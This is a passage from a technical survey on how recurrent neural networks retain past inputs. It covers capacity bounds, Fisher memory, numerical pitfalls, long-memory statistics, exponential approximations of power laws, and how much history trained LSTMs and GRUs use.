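| 0.9 | 0.006 | 175 | 100% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 100% | 99.2% |
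| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 99.5% |

Decay affects capacity when there is noise. The last N inputs to a noise-free chain can be recovered equally well at any link weight, but recovering them from a noisy chain requires slow decay.

In a network with an orthogonal matrix scaled down by a constant factor, slow decay also lets inputs older than N steps interfere with newer ones. White and colleagues define the recall limit as the first lag at which m falls below one half. With 400 units and ε = 0.0001, the recall limit was longest when the matrix shrank the state by about 1% per step. By their approximation, the limit is then about 220 steps, whereas a chain with link weights close to 1 recalls all 400. But the chain fails if a single unit is removed, while the orthogonal network loses little as long as its readout is retrained afterwards.

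Adding units to a large orthogonal network doesn't raise its best recall limit if the noise variance ε is small and fixed. The limit stays at about 0.37/ε steps, or 37 steps at ε = 0.01. White and colleagues fix the total length of the input vector at 1, so more units spread the same signal more thinly while each adds its own noise. With that length fixed, the limit grows in proportion to the number of units N only if ε shrinks as 1/N. The limit also grows in proportion to N if each unit's input weight stays the same size, but the units must then hold values that grow roughly as √N, which tanh units can't do.

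White and colleagues found no such proportional growth in their simulations of networks whose matrices have independent Gaussian entries. Without noise, these networks can in principle recall N inputs, but the readout weights needed grow exponentially with network size.

### Fisher memory

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, measure memory with the Fisher memory curve, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio of an old input in the state, relative to the ratio when it entered. For a linear network with Gaussian noise, the curve's value is the squared length of the input's trace, after scaling down each direction according to the noise that has built up there.

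For the scalar cell, the curve is (1 − w²)·w²ⁿ, the same expression as the noise-free m(n), and its total is again 1. But the two measures differ for larger networks. Ganguli and colleagues prove that the total is exactly 1 for every normal matrix of any size. A normal network is equivalent to separate scalar cells that divide the input's power among them, so adding cells only divides that power further.

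A network with a total of 1 can hold more than one input. At ε = 0.0001, an input enters with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000, and spreading that evenly over 400 lags would leave a ratio of 25 for each.

Non-normal networks can exceed 1, up to a limit of N, because they can amplify an old input more than the noise that entered after it. In the chain, if g is above 1, an input has passed through more amplifying links than most of the noise around it, so the noise stays bounded relative to the signal. Ganguli's *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory* describes how the total grows with the length of the chain. The last column gives the total for 100 units.

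| Link weight g | Growth of the total with N | Total for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Levels off | 2.4 |
| 1 | As log N | 5.2 |
| 1.05 | In proportion to N | 12 |

A network can reach the limit of N only if it contains a chain that amplifies its input faster than linearly for about N steps, and if the input weights feed the start of that chain. A change of coordinates may hide the chain.

This advantage disappears without noise. For networks with distinct eigenvalues, Ballarin and colleagues derive a formula for m(n) that contains only the eigenvalues of W. The matrix diag(0.9, 0.91) and the non-normal matrix with the same diagonal and a 5 in the corner therefore have identical noise-free capacities at every lag, provided the input reaches both eigenvectors.

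Saturation also limits amplification. For networks of N saturating units, Ganguli and colleagues show that the total Fisher memory can grow no faster than √N. A chain of layers achieves this growth if layer k has k units and each unit averages the layer before it. The averaging suppresses the noise, while the signal in each unit stays the same size. Their example uses about 9,000 units in 135 layers to remember 135 steps.

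The state can retain a longer history when inputs are sparse, as when one important item arrives among long stretches of silence. Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2010) study sequences in which most inputs are zero in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*. They use a nonlinear readout that selects the input history with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the state. If a fraction f of the inputs is nonzero and noise is negligible, the number of recoverable time steps scales as N/(f·log(1/f)), which can exceed N.

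### Why measured capacities are often wrong

Many published memory capacities of linear networks differ from the theoretical value of N. Ballarin and colleagues attribute this to two numerical errors, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it.

Simulations overestimate memory capacity. In a finite run, the N state components correlate slightly with any old input by chance, and because the correlations are squared, each one adds to the estimate. With T time steps, the error at lag n is about N/(T − n). For 100 units with a true capacity of 100, the errors over lags up to 500 add up to about 69 in a run of 1,000 steps and about 5 in a run of 10,000.

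Rounding error lowers the estimated capacity. The standard formula inverts the covariance matrix of the state, which is nearly singular for random weights. Each further step of lag adds a trace to the sequence U, WU, W²U and so on, but most of each new trace lies in directions that earlier traces already cover. By Ballarin and colleagues' approximation, the part of the hundredth trace that lies in a new direction has a length of about 10⁻²⁰ in a 100-unit random network. Double-precision arithmetic loses a part that small when it is added to numbers of ordinary size. Numerical error of this kind limited the measured capacity of Jaeger's 400-unit random linear network to about 120.

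Ballarin and colleagues avoid the inversion by computing the capacity from a singular value decomposition of the traces, and they recover the full N. They conclude that when a change in architecture, such as sparser weights, appears to raise the capacity of a linear network, the increase is a numerical artefact.

That conclusion holds for exact arithmetic without noise, but it is too strong as practical advice. Jaeger attributes the missing 280 to rounding in the network's own updates, so a readout of the running network can't recover those inputs either. Rounding acts much like a small amount of noise, and the comparison of chains, orthogonal matrices and random matrices shows that architecture matters when there is noise.

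### What trained cells hold

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the capacity of trained simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs. They tried hundreds to thousands of training settings for each architecture and task so that they would not mistake poor training for low capacity.

In the test of input memory, a network received a vector of 64 random numbers and had to reproduce it after 12 steps. Networks with fewer than 64 units per layer made errors, and those with more reproduced the vector almost perfectly. The error followed the same curve for every architecture, so each architecture held about one real number per unit. The LSTM did no better than the others, although it carries two numbers per unit (its cell state and its output).

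This test is easier than Jaeger's because the network has to keep only one vector, whereas in Jaeger's test every new input competes with the old ones. It also runs for only 12 steps, which is too few to reveal slow decay. The result supports a limit of about one number per unit but doesn't show how m(n) falls as the lag grows.

Gates use parameters that could otherwise go toward more units. An LSTM has four recurrent matrices where a simple RNN has one, so at equal parameter counts a large simple RNN has about twice as many units and can store about twice as many numbers. Yet when Collins and colleagues trained the networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, all architectures with the same number of parameters scored nearly the same. They infer that the capacity to store past inputs did not limit performance. Their text sequences were only 50 characters long, so the inference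 may not hold for tasks with longer histories.

Collins and colleagues also measured a separate kind of memory, which is how much a network can store about its task in its weights. They trained networks to assign random labels to random binary vectors and divided the information learned by the number of parameters. The networks stored about 5 bits per parameter, with a range of 3 to 6, and the simple RNN stored slightly more than the GRU and the LSTM. At that rate, the 40,000 recurrent weights of a 200-unit simple RNN can store about 200,000 bits about the task, while its state can hold about 200 numbers from the current sequence.

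## Is forgetting always exponential?

Most of the bounds so far are exponential, though they don't hold for orthogonal matrices and latched units. Statisticians have a separate test, based only on how fast a system's output loses correlation with its own past.

### Long and short memory in statistics

The test applies to stationary series, whose mean, variance and autocovariances don't change over time. The autocovariance γ(k) is the covariance between two values k steps apart. A series has long memory if its autocovariances sum to infinity over all lags, and short memory if the sum is finite.

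A scalar linear cell with independent random inputs has a correlation of wᵏ at lag k. For w = 0.999 these correlations add up to 1,000, and because the sum is finite, the memory counts as short. A correlation that falls as the power law k^(−0.2) has no finite sum. Its first million terms add up to about 79,000.

"Short" here describes how the correlation behaves as the lag grows without bound, not at the lags a user may care about. From lag 2 to roughly lag 1,450, the short-memory correlation 0.999ᵏ is larger than the power law. At lag 10,000 it is 0.00005, while the power law is still at 0.16.

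*A Statistical Investigation of Long Memory in Language and Music* (Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui, 2019) measures the strength of long memory with a parameter d, which is 0 for short memory and between 0 and 0.5 for long memory. At long lags the autocovariance falls roughly as k^(−(1−2d)), so the power law above has d = 0.4.

### What the theorems establish

Can a recurrent network generate a long-memory series? Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?*, study a network that receives its own noisy output as its next input:

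```
yₜ = output(hₜ) + εₜ
xₜ = yₜ₋₁
```

The noise ε is independent from step to step, has a finite variance and can take any value. The analysis leaves out external input because a network could pass on long memory from its input without having any of its own.

The proofs rely on geometric ergodicity, which means that the probability distribution of later states approaches one fixed distribution exponentially fast from any starting state. The autocovariances then fall exponentially too, so the series has short memory.

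| Process | Condition for geometric ergodicity |
|---|---|
| Linear | Spectral radius of the transition matrix below 1 (necessary and sufficient) |
| Simple RNN | Continuous and bounded activation and output functions |
| LSTM | Inputs between −1 and 1, outputs bounded, and forget gates below a common limit a < 1 |

In the linear case, the transition matrix includes the feedback from output to input. For a scalar cell with recurrent weight w, input weight u and output weight v, the matrix's spectral radius is |w + uv|, so w = 0.9 and uv = 0.2 give 1.1. At w + uv = 1 the state is a random walk whose variance keeps growing, so the series isn't stationary and the terms "short memory" and "long memory" don't apply to it. A linear network therefore can't produce a stationary series with long memory.

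For nonlinear networks, the general theorem requires that one noise-free step take any state x to a state with norm at most a·|x| + b, where a < 1. The network then pulls states far from the origin back toward it, and the noise mixes the nearer ones. A tanh network meets this requirement whatever its weights, even if it doesn't shrink small differences between states, because its units stay between −1 and 1.

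The LSTM's forget-gate condition is

```
σ(‖W_f‖ + ‖U_f‖ + ‖b_f‖) ≤ a < 1
```

where the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values and the norm of the bias is its largest absolute entry. Any finite weights satisfy this, so it allows the same extremely long half-lives as the earlier bound on the direct path. Zhao and colleagues conclude from it that the forget gate is the main influence on an LSTM's memory. That is plausible, but a condition that every LSTM meets is weak evidence for it. The assumptions also conflict, because inputs that contain unbounded noise can't all lie between −1 and 1.

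### Why noise erases a latched bit

The tanh unit with weight 2 keeps a sign indefinitely if its inputs stay weak. Under the theorem for simple RNNs, it forgets exponentially because the theorem includes noise, which eventually flips the sign. This happens, for example, if the weight of 2 includes the loop through the output and Gaussian noise is the only other input.

When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it falls below −2 in 2.3% of steps, and a value that low flips any positive state at once. The state therefore keeps its sign for at most 44 steps on average. When the standard deviation is 0.1, a flip from the resting state needs at least one noise value opposite in sign to the state and larger than the critical 0.53 in magnitude. Such a value occurs only once in 20 million steps on average, so the average time between flips is at least that long.

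If sign flips come at random, an average of T steps apart, the correlation between the present sign and the sign n steps later falls roughly as e^(−2n/T). The half-life is about 0.35·T, or 7 million steps for an average gap of 20 million. This forgetting is exponential, but too slow to notice in a run of a few thousand steps.

The theorem also requires the noise to reach the hidden state, a condition Zhao and colleagues don't include. A unit with recurrent weight 2 and input weight 0 satisfies their conditions for a simple RNN, but its sign never changes. If it is equally likely to start at either resting state, its output has the same autocovariance at every lag, so the autocovariances have an infinite sum. The proof misses this case because it treats the noise as entering every component of the state, while the model adds it only to the output.

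Pathak and Chakraborty (2026), in *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics*, extend the result to forecasting networks built around an LSTM. Their theory adds vanishingly small noise to the hidden and cell states, which lets the process reach every region of its state space. Noise that small could take an extremely long time to flip a latched bit, and they leave it out of the networks they use.

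They also simulated pairs of networks that started in different states and received the same noise. The distance between the two shrank by a factor of about 0.57 per step, a half-life of 1.2 steps. The simulation confirms the exponential shape, but its networks weren't trained on the epidemic data, so it isn't evidence about how long a trained LSTM remembers.

Many real inputs are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A latched sign can last forever if the inputs stay below the critical size.

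### How a few exponentials imitate a power law

A power law is itself a mixture of exponentials. McLean (2016), in *Exponential Sum Approximations for $t^{-\beta}$*, starts from the identity

```
t^(−β) = (1/Γ(β)) · ∫ p^(β−1) · e^(−pt) dp        (p from 0 to ∞)
```

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant factor here. The integral contains exponentials with every decay rate p, including rates arbitrarily close to zero. A network with a fixed number of components and constant gates has only a few rates, but over a limited range a few are enough.

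Bochud and Challet (2008), in *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials*, give a method for choosing exponentials whose weighted sum approximates a power law. For n^(−1.15), the method needs five exponentials to cover lags from 1 to 1,000, with half-lives of 0.6, 3.4, 19, 107 and 603 steps. Five LSTM components could produce these half-lives with constant forget gates of 0.32, 0.82, 0.964, 0.9936 and 0.99885. The slower components get smaller weights in the sum.

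| Lag n | Power law n^(−1.15) | Sum of five exponentials | Sum relative to power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 106% |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.00035 | 0.00036 | 102% |
| 3,000 | 0.00010 | 0.000036 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.00000001 | 0.05% |

Up to lag 1,000, the sum stays within about 10% of the power law. Beyond that, only the slowest component is left and the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Someone who measured only up to lag 1,000 could easily mistake this network for one with power-law memory. A similar spread of time scales may explain the near power-law gradient curves of trained GRUs.

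Each further exponential extends the range by a factor of 5.6, so ten would reach lag 5.6 million. High accuracy takes more exponentials. McLean needed 43 to match t^(−0.75) to about one part in 100 million over times spanning a factor of ten million.

In *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Li, E and colleagues (2020) find that approximating a target with long-term memory takes many neurons. This doesn't conflict with the result above, because their analysis covers a broad class of linear targets, and a power law over a limited range is unusually easy to approximate with a sum of exponentials.

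A network that runs on a computer keeps the cut-off even when its gates change over time. A state of two hundred single-precision numbers has at most 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible values. With independent random inputs, the state is therefore a finite Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one and on chance. Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui prove that any series computed from such a chain has short memory, provided the chain can reach every state from every other, doesn't run in a fixed cycle and has a transition matrix with distinct eigenvalues. Their proof puts no useful limit on how large the time constant can be.

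*Slower is Better* (2021) proposes an LSTM forget gate that rises with the age of the stored value. The gate equals (k/(k + 1))^p at step k after a starting time, so the fraction of the value left after n steps is (n + 1)^(−p). With p = 0.3, 20% is left after 200 steps and 13% after 1,000. To follow this schedule indefinitely, the cell would need an unbounded step counter, which a state of fixed size and precision can't hold.

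### Time scales in a trained language model

In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) derive how an LSTM should distribute its time constants to approximate power-law forgetting. A unit's time constant T is the number of steps in which a stored value falls to 37% of its original size. If the values of T follow an inverse gamma distribution with shape d and scale 1, the average of e^(−t/T) over the units is exactly (1 + t)^(−d). Most units then forget quickly, and a small share forget very slowly.

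They trained one LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and another on artificial text that preserved only the statistics of adjacent words. An inverse gamma distribution fitted the first network's time constants better than a narrow bell curve did, while the bell curve was the better fit for the second network. This suggests that training adapts the spread of time scales to the text. However, they calculated each time constant from a unit's average forget gate, which overstates the unit's memory if the gate sometimes closes.

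A further experiment fixed the time constants in advance instead of letting the network learn them. In the middle of three layers, 80% of the units had time constants below 20 steps, and the rest ranged up to the thousands. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 61.4 to 59.7. It fell from 2,252 to 2,101 for words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text, but hardly changed for the most common words. The gain may not come from the slow units alone, since the experiment also fixed the first layer's time constants at 3 or 4 steps.

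### Long memory in language, music and LSTM states

To test for long memory in real data, Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui converted words and sound recordings into sequences of vectors and estimated d for each coordinate. The total across coordinates was above zero for all six sources, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶.

| Source | Average d | Drop in autocovariance when the lag doubles, at that d |
|---|---|---|
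| Children's books | 0.064 | 45% |
| Penn Treebank | 0.163 | 37% |
| King James Bible | 0.192 | 35% |
| Bach cello suite | 0.100 | 43% |
| Miles Davis, *Kind of Blue* | 0.322 | 22% |
| Songs by Oum Kalthoum | 0.343 | 20% |

d depends on how one turns the data into vectors. The Bach figure comes from a neural network's features, while the other two music figures come from standard audio features. With those standard features, d for Bach is 0.308, and most of the apparent difference from the other music disappears.

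Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui then examined three kinds of recurrent network trained to predict the Penn Treebank text: an LSTM, a simplified LSTM, and a structurally constrained recurrent network with some slowly changing units. They gave each network 65,536 steps of independent random noise, 100 times, and estimated d for its hidden state. A network that had learned the text's long memory should turn noise into a long-memory series, but none of them did. The estimate for the trained LSTM averaged −0.0009, well within the margin of error of zero.

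A second test used noise with the opposite of the text's long memory, so that a network with the right memory would cancel it and score zero. The trained LSTM scored −0.008, only just significantly below zero (p = 0.04), while an untrained LSTM scored −0.062. Training brought the LSTM much closer to zero, but probably not by giving it long memory, because that should also have appeared in the first test.

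Both tests measure only very slow fluctuations, because the estimate uses the 256 lowest frequencies, which correspond to cycles of 256 steps or more. An LSTM that imitated a power law only up to lag 50 would therefore appear memoryless. The noise also differs from word vectors, so gates that stay open on text may close on noise. The results are good evidence against power-law memory over many hundreds of steps in these networks under random input, but they provide little evidence about shorter ranges.

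### A filter with polynomial weights

Zhao and colleagues tried to slow the decay by giving the network direct access to its past. Their memory-augmented RNN has a second group of hidden units, which receives a weighted sum of the latest 100 inputs:

```
Fₜ = Σⱼ wⱼ · xₜ₋ⱼ₊₁                 (j from 1 to 100)
wⱼ = Πᵢ (i − d)/(i + 1)             (i from 0 to j − 1)
```

The network learns d, either as a constant or as a gate that changes over time. For d = 0.4, the first three weights have sizes of 0.4, 0.12 and 0.064, the tenth 0.011 and the hundredth 0.0004. In the memory-augmented LSTM, a similar sum over the last 100 cell states replaces the forget gate.

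They define a network as having long memory if its weights on past inputs fall as k^(−d−1). This is a weaker requirement than the statistical test. At d = 0.4, the weights fall as k^(−1.4) and have a finite sum, so with independent inputs the output's autocovariances also have a finite sum. Cutting the filter off after 100 terms makes the eventual decay exponential in any case. The filter also enlarges the state, because the network must store the last 100 inputs or cell states.

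The tests covered one-step forecasts of an artificial long-memory series, the size of daily movements in the Dow Jones index, daily motorway traffic and tree-ring widths. The table gives the average error over 100 random starts for the versions with a changing d.

| Data | Simple RNN | Simple RNN with filter | LSTM | LSTM with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | 1.162 | 1.088 | 1.134 | 1.149 |
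| Dow Jones (× 100) | 0.2605 | 0.2487 | 0.2492 | 0.2531 |
| Traffic | 336.4 | 333.7 | 337.6 | 337.8 |
| Tree rings | 0.2871 | 0.2818 | 0.2833 | 0.2859 |

The filter lowered the simple RNN's average error by 6.4% on the artificial series, 4.5% on the Dow Jones, 1.8% on tree rings and 0.8% on traffic. A simple RNN that received the same past values without the fixed pattern of weights did not improve on the artificial series and improved less on the other three datasets, so the pattern itself seems to help.

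Much of the gain may come from easier training. When Zhao and colleagues compared only the best of the 100 runs, the filter's advantage over the simple RNN shrank to 2.3% on the artificial series and 0.6% on tree rings, and the simple RNN was slightly ahead on the other two datasets.

Adding the filter to the LSTM made the average error slightly worse on all four datasets, and the researchers suspect this is because training was difficult. Shortening the filter from 100 terms to 25 improved the results enough to beat the ordinary LSTM on the artificial series and on traffic. On a set of 382 paper reviews with five possible ratings, a network whose first layer was an LSTM with a 50-term filter averaged 31.1% accuracy, against 30.2% with an ordinary LSTM in that layer.

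## How much history do trained networks use?

A trained network may retain less of its input than the same cell could with other weights, and its output may use only part of what it retains. Researchers often publish figures for the memory of recurrent networks without specifying which of these amounts they describe.

### The source of the 3-to-5 and 1,000-step figures

Su and Kuo credit both figures to the 2000 paper in which Gers and colleagues added the forget gate. Some earlier experiments also fit the figures. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the original LSTM, which had no forget gate, against networks trained with real-time recurrent learning (RTRL). RTRL computes essentially the same gradient as backpropagation through time but works forward through the sequence.

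| What the network must keep | Minimum lag | Network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two symbols | 4 | One recurrent unit, RTRL | 22% to 78% of runs succeeded, depending on the learning rate |
| One of two symbols | 10 | One recurrent unit, RTRL | No run succeeded within 5 million sequences |
| One of two symbols | 100 | LSTM with one memory cell | Every run succeeded, after about 5,000 sequences on average |
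| One of two symbols, among random distractors | 1,001 | LSTM with two memory cells | Success after 49,000 to 203,000 sequences on average |
| The sum of two marked numbers | 500 | LSTM with four memory cells | Success after 853,000 sequences on average |

The 1,000-step result therefore concerns remembering one bit, whereas Su and Kuo refer to memorising sequences of more than 1,000 units. The memory was reliable, since success required an error below 0.2 on 10,000 consecutive random sequences.

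The addition task is more demanding. The first marked number was always among the first ten elements of a sequence at least 1,000 long, so the network had to retain its value for at least 990 steps. The sum could lie between −2 and 2, and an answer counted as correct if it was off by less than 0.16. After training, the LSTM got one of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

The lower figure fits the RTRL results, which come from one training method applied to one recurrent unit. Trained networks of this kind sometimes did better. In other researchers' experiments, some RTRL runs learned the embedded Reber grammar, a set of artificial strings in which the network must remember the second symbol for about nine steps or more.

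A simple RNN with suitable weights has no such limit. Zhu and colleagues give a construction with two units that keeps a marked bit through any amount of noise. With numbers that satisfy their conditions, it is

```
loading unit:   aₜ = g(0.5·xₜ + 2·flagₜ − 2)
storage unit:   mₜ = g(mₜ₋₁ + 0.5·aₜ₋₁ + 0.5)
```

Here xₜ is +1 or −1, the flag is 1 at the marked step and 0 otherwise, and g clips values to the range from −1 to 1. The units start at a = −1 and m = 0. Without a flag, the loading unit stays at −1, which cancels the 0.5 in the second line, so the storage unit doesn't change. At the flag, the loading unit becomes 0.5 or −0.5, and one step later the storage unit moves to 0.75 or 0.25. It stays there however many random bits follow.

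Su and Kuo also give the range of 3 to 5 as the memory length that language modelling is "widely believed" to require. They point out that their extended LSTM predicted text best with three scaling factors. But those factors repeat in a cycle along the sequence, so their number doesn't measure how much history the network uses.

### Memory that depends on the training examples

Whether a cell learns a long memory can depend on its training examples. Vecoven and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs on a task with an adjustable minimum lag. Both cells did no better than guessing when every sample required a long memory, but did extremely well when the data also included short lags, even though long-lag samples could still occur. They conclude that suitable weights exist for the long-lag samples but that GRUs and LSTMs need some easier samples to find them efficiently. In another test, where every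 sample required a memory of 600 steps, both cells again did no better than guessing.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a real long-lag problem has no short-lag examples in its training set, because many earlier algorithms could sometimes generalise from very short training sequences to very long test sequences. Their LSTM succeeded at 1,000 steps under this harder condition.

The forget gate may explain part of the difference. The original cell starts training with a weight of 1 on its old state. A forget gate with a pre-activation of 0 instead halves the old state at every step, so almost no training signal remains after 200 steps. Short lags avoid this problem, and a gate that opens to bridge a short lag also makes the next longer lag easier to learn. But the two sets of experiments used different tasks and training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the gate.

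Weights that hold information for a long time aren't necessarily rare. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tested the task Bengio and colleagues had used to show that long-term dependencies are hard to learn. In this task, the first few inputs determine the sequence's class and the rest are noise. The LSTM solved it on sequences of 1,000 steps after about 450,000 training sequences. Guessing weights at random solved it faster than the LSTM or any other method with published results. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber add that guessing is not a good algorithm in general, since it fails on tasks that need many weights or precise weight values.

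The length of the training window doesn't strictly limit how much history a network can use either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing the Memory Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks* that if training passes the error back only T steps, the network can memorise sequences of at most T elements. But cutting off the gradient doesn't change the forward pass, so it may keep training from finding a network with longer memory without making such a network impossible.

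### Retained by the state, used by the output

Suppose a linear network has two state components with recurrent weights 0.9 and 0.99, and its output depends only on the first. After 100 steps, the second component retains 37% of an input's original contribution, but the output retains only 0.003%. A new readout trained on the whole state could therefore recover far more of the input than the network uses. Measuring use requires changing the input and observing how the existing output changes.

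Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the hidden states directly with the inputs. They represent each word as a point in space and a sentence as the convex hull of its words, which is the smallest convex region that contains all the points. They then map the hidden states into the same space and measure how well the two regions and their centres match. This method ignores word order, because a set of points has the same convex hull in any order. It can also miss a word that the state retains in a form unlike the word's vector, for example with all signs reversed, even though a readout could still recover the word.

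Studies that change the input instead can separate the effect of word order from that of content. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) dropped and shuffled distant words in an LSTM language model's context. They found that the model used nearby words precisely and distant ones only vaguely.

The running total from the first section shows why it helps to do both. The total depends heavily on distant inputs but not at all on their order.

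An average over a whole text can also hide a long memory that matters only occasionally. If one word in 100 depends on distant context, and removing that context cuts the word's predicted probability to about a seventh of its original value, the text's perplexity rises by only 2%. A small average effect is good evidence that a model rarely needs distant words, but weaker evidence that it can't use them.

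### A map of influential characters

*Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (Madsen, 2019) examined individual predictions. The networks read English text one character at a time and predicted the whole current word after each character, starting with the space before the word. The task gradually shifts from needing long memory to needing short memory, because at the space a network can use only the earlier words, while towards the end of the word the letters nearly determine the answer.

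Madsen trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 600 units, and a Nested LSTM, in which a second LSTM computes the cell-state update. For each prediction, Madsen measured the gradient of the correct word's score with respect to every earlier character and coloured each character by the size of its gradient.

| Network | Correct words in the test data | Letters needed to predict "grammar", first time | Letters needed, second time |
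|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 52.0% | At least 4 | 1 |
| LSTM | 51.4% | At least 4 | At least 4 |
| Nested LSTM | 47.1% | At least 4 | At least 4 |

The GRU and the LSTM had almost the same overall accuracy, but the GRU did better when it had seen few or no letters of the current word, and the LSTM did better once it had seen more. This result doesn't depend on the gradient map, and it supports Madsen's conclusion that the GRU made better use of earlier words. The GRU had a quarter fewer recurrent parameters than the LSTM.

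The map is harder to interpret. When the networks had seen only the first letter of "schools", the LSTM's gradients were spread over almost the entire sentence, but its suggestions were far from correct. Madsen takes this as a sign that the LSTM could memorise the distant words without understanding the context. The gradients show only that small changes to the characters in those words would have changed the score of the correct word.

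The "grammar" example also has two possible explanations. The GRU may have retained the earlier occurrence of the word, or the words in between may have made "grammar" likely. Replacing the earlier occurrence and running the network again would distinguish between these explanations.

Madsen warns that the findings may not generalise to other data or settings. The text samples were at most 200 characters (a few dozen words), so the experiment can't show how either cell behaves at lags of hundreds of words. It also doesn't measure a decay rate, because it compares selected predictions rather than averaging influence at each lag.

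### When a fixed window is enough

If a network's output depends only on recent inputs, a model without lasting state could produce the same output. Miller and Hardt proved in 2018 that a stable recurrent model can be replaced by one that sees only a fixed window of recent inputs. For a simple RNN with ‖W‖ < 1, this follows because the state update is a contraction.

Take a tanh network with 200 units and start a copy of it in the zero state k steps before the end. The copy receives the same last k inputs but knows nothing of the earlier ones. Since each unit of the full network lies between −1 and 1, its state at the moment the copy starts has a length of at most √200, about 14.1. Each later step multiplies the distance between the two states by at most ‖W‖, so

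```
final difference ≤ ‖W‖ᵏ · √200
```

The table gives the window that guarantees a difference of at most 0.01.

| Spectral norm ‖W‖ | Sufficient window in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 722 |
| 0.999 | 7,251 |

The copy, when unrolled over the window, is an ordinary feed-forward network with one layer per step. Recurrence is still useful, because a model with a window of 7,251 steps must store or reprocess all those inputs, while the recurrent network needs only its 200 numbers. The bound is a worst case, and a much shorter window can be enough when the inputs are strong.

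For an LSTM, the condition must limit the indirect path as well as the forget gates. Let f̄ be an upper limit on all forget gates, and let the norm of a matrix be its largest row sum of absolute values. If the cell state starts at zero, a sufficient condition for two copies with the same inputs to converge exponentially is

```
¼‖W_f‖/(1 − f̄) + ¼‖W_i‖ + ‖W_c‖  <  (1 − f̄)·(1 − ¼‖W_o‖)
```

The left side bounds how much the old output can affect the new cell state through the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid, and 1/(1 − f̄) is the largest value the cell state can reach. On the right, 1 − f̄ is the smallest loss on the direct path, which feedback through the output gate reduces further.

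If only the candidate depends on the old output, the condition becomes ‖W_c‖ < 1 − f̄. With forget gates of up to 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights into each candidate must sum to less than 0.1, and with gates of up to 0.99, to less than 0.01. An LSTM with a long direct path therefore meets this condition only if its recurrent weights are tiny. The condition assumes fully open input and output gates, so many LSTMs that violate it still forget.

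No fixed window of recent inputs is enough to reproduce the state of a latched network. After a single 1 followed by zeros, the tanh unit with weight 2 stays positive, but a copy that starts after the 1 stays at 0, however many zeros it reads. We can test a trained network the same way, by running a copy on only the last k inputs of typical sequences and increasing k until the outputs agree. The final k is the length of history that the output uses on those sequences, whether or not the network meets a stability condition.

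### Why training may keep less than the cell can hold

A network that can retain old inputs may still do better without them if recent inputs already carry the same information. Fokam and colleagues derive this for linear RNNs, extending a 2025 theory by Proca and colleagues from uncorrelated to correlated inputs.

In the simplest case, a cell has one state component with recurrent weight w, and its output after the last input is

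```
ŷ = g · (xₜ + w·xₜ₋₁ + w²·xₜ₋₂ + …)
```

where the gain g is the product of the input and output weights. The inputs have variance 1, and their correlation falls by a factor of r for each step between them. The target has a covariance of qⁿ with the input at lag n, so q measures the task's demand for the past. The average loss is then

```
loss = constant − g·Σₙ qⁿwⁿ + ½·g²·Σₙ Σₘ wⁿwᵐ·r^|n−m|
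```

The middle term lowers the loss when the cell retains the inputs the target depends on. The double sum is the variance of the state, and the correlation r appears only there. For a long sequence with w = 0.6, raising r from 0 to 0.9 increases this variance from 1.6 to 5.2, because neighbouring inputs then reinforce each other. A positive w therefore adds more to the loss as r rises, while a negative w makes neighbouring inputs partly cancel.

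Setting the derivatives with respect to g and w to zero gives a condition for the best recurrent weight on long sequences:

```
w/(1 − w²) + r/(1 − r²w²) = q/(1 − q·w)
```

With uncorrelated inputs, the solution is w = q. At w = 0 the condition reduces to r = q, so memory disappears when r equals q. The table shows the solutions for q = 0.6, which match the weights that Fokam and colleagues found by simulating training. The last column gives the weights on the three latest inputs if each weight can be set freely.

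| Input correlation r | Learned weight w with one component | Best weights at lags 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1, 0.60, 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.90, 0.27, 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.50 | 2.42, −0.73, −0.44 |

At r = 0.6, the latest input alone has exactly the correlations with earlier inputs that the task requires, so storing those earlier inputs would not help. At r = 0.9, the latest input is more strongly correlated with earlier inputs than the target is, and the cell partly subtracts them. This is not a further loss of memory, because the decay depends only on the absolute value of w.

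In the simulations with r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, w first rose above zero and then fell. If training stops early, a network can therefore have a longer memory than it would after further training.

Fokam and colleagues also give a switching condition for other patterns of demand and correlation. If the target depends positively on the latest input, a cell that starts with small weights develops a positive memory when

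```
covariance of target and previous input       covariance of the two latest inputs
―――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――   >   ―――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――
covariance of target and latest input         variance of the latest input
```

This condition does not involve the sequence length or correlations over longer lags, though both can affect how much memory the cell develops beyond the threshold.

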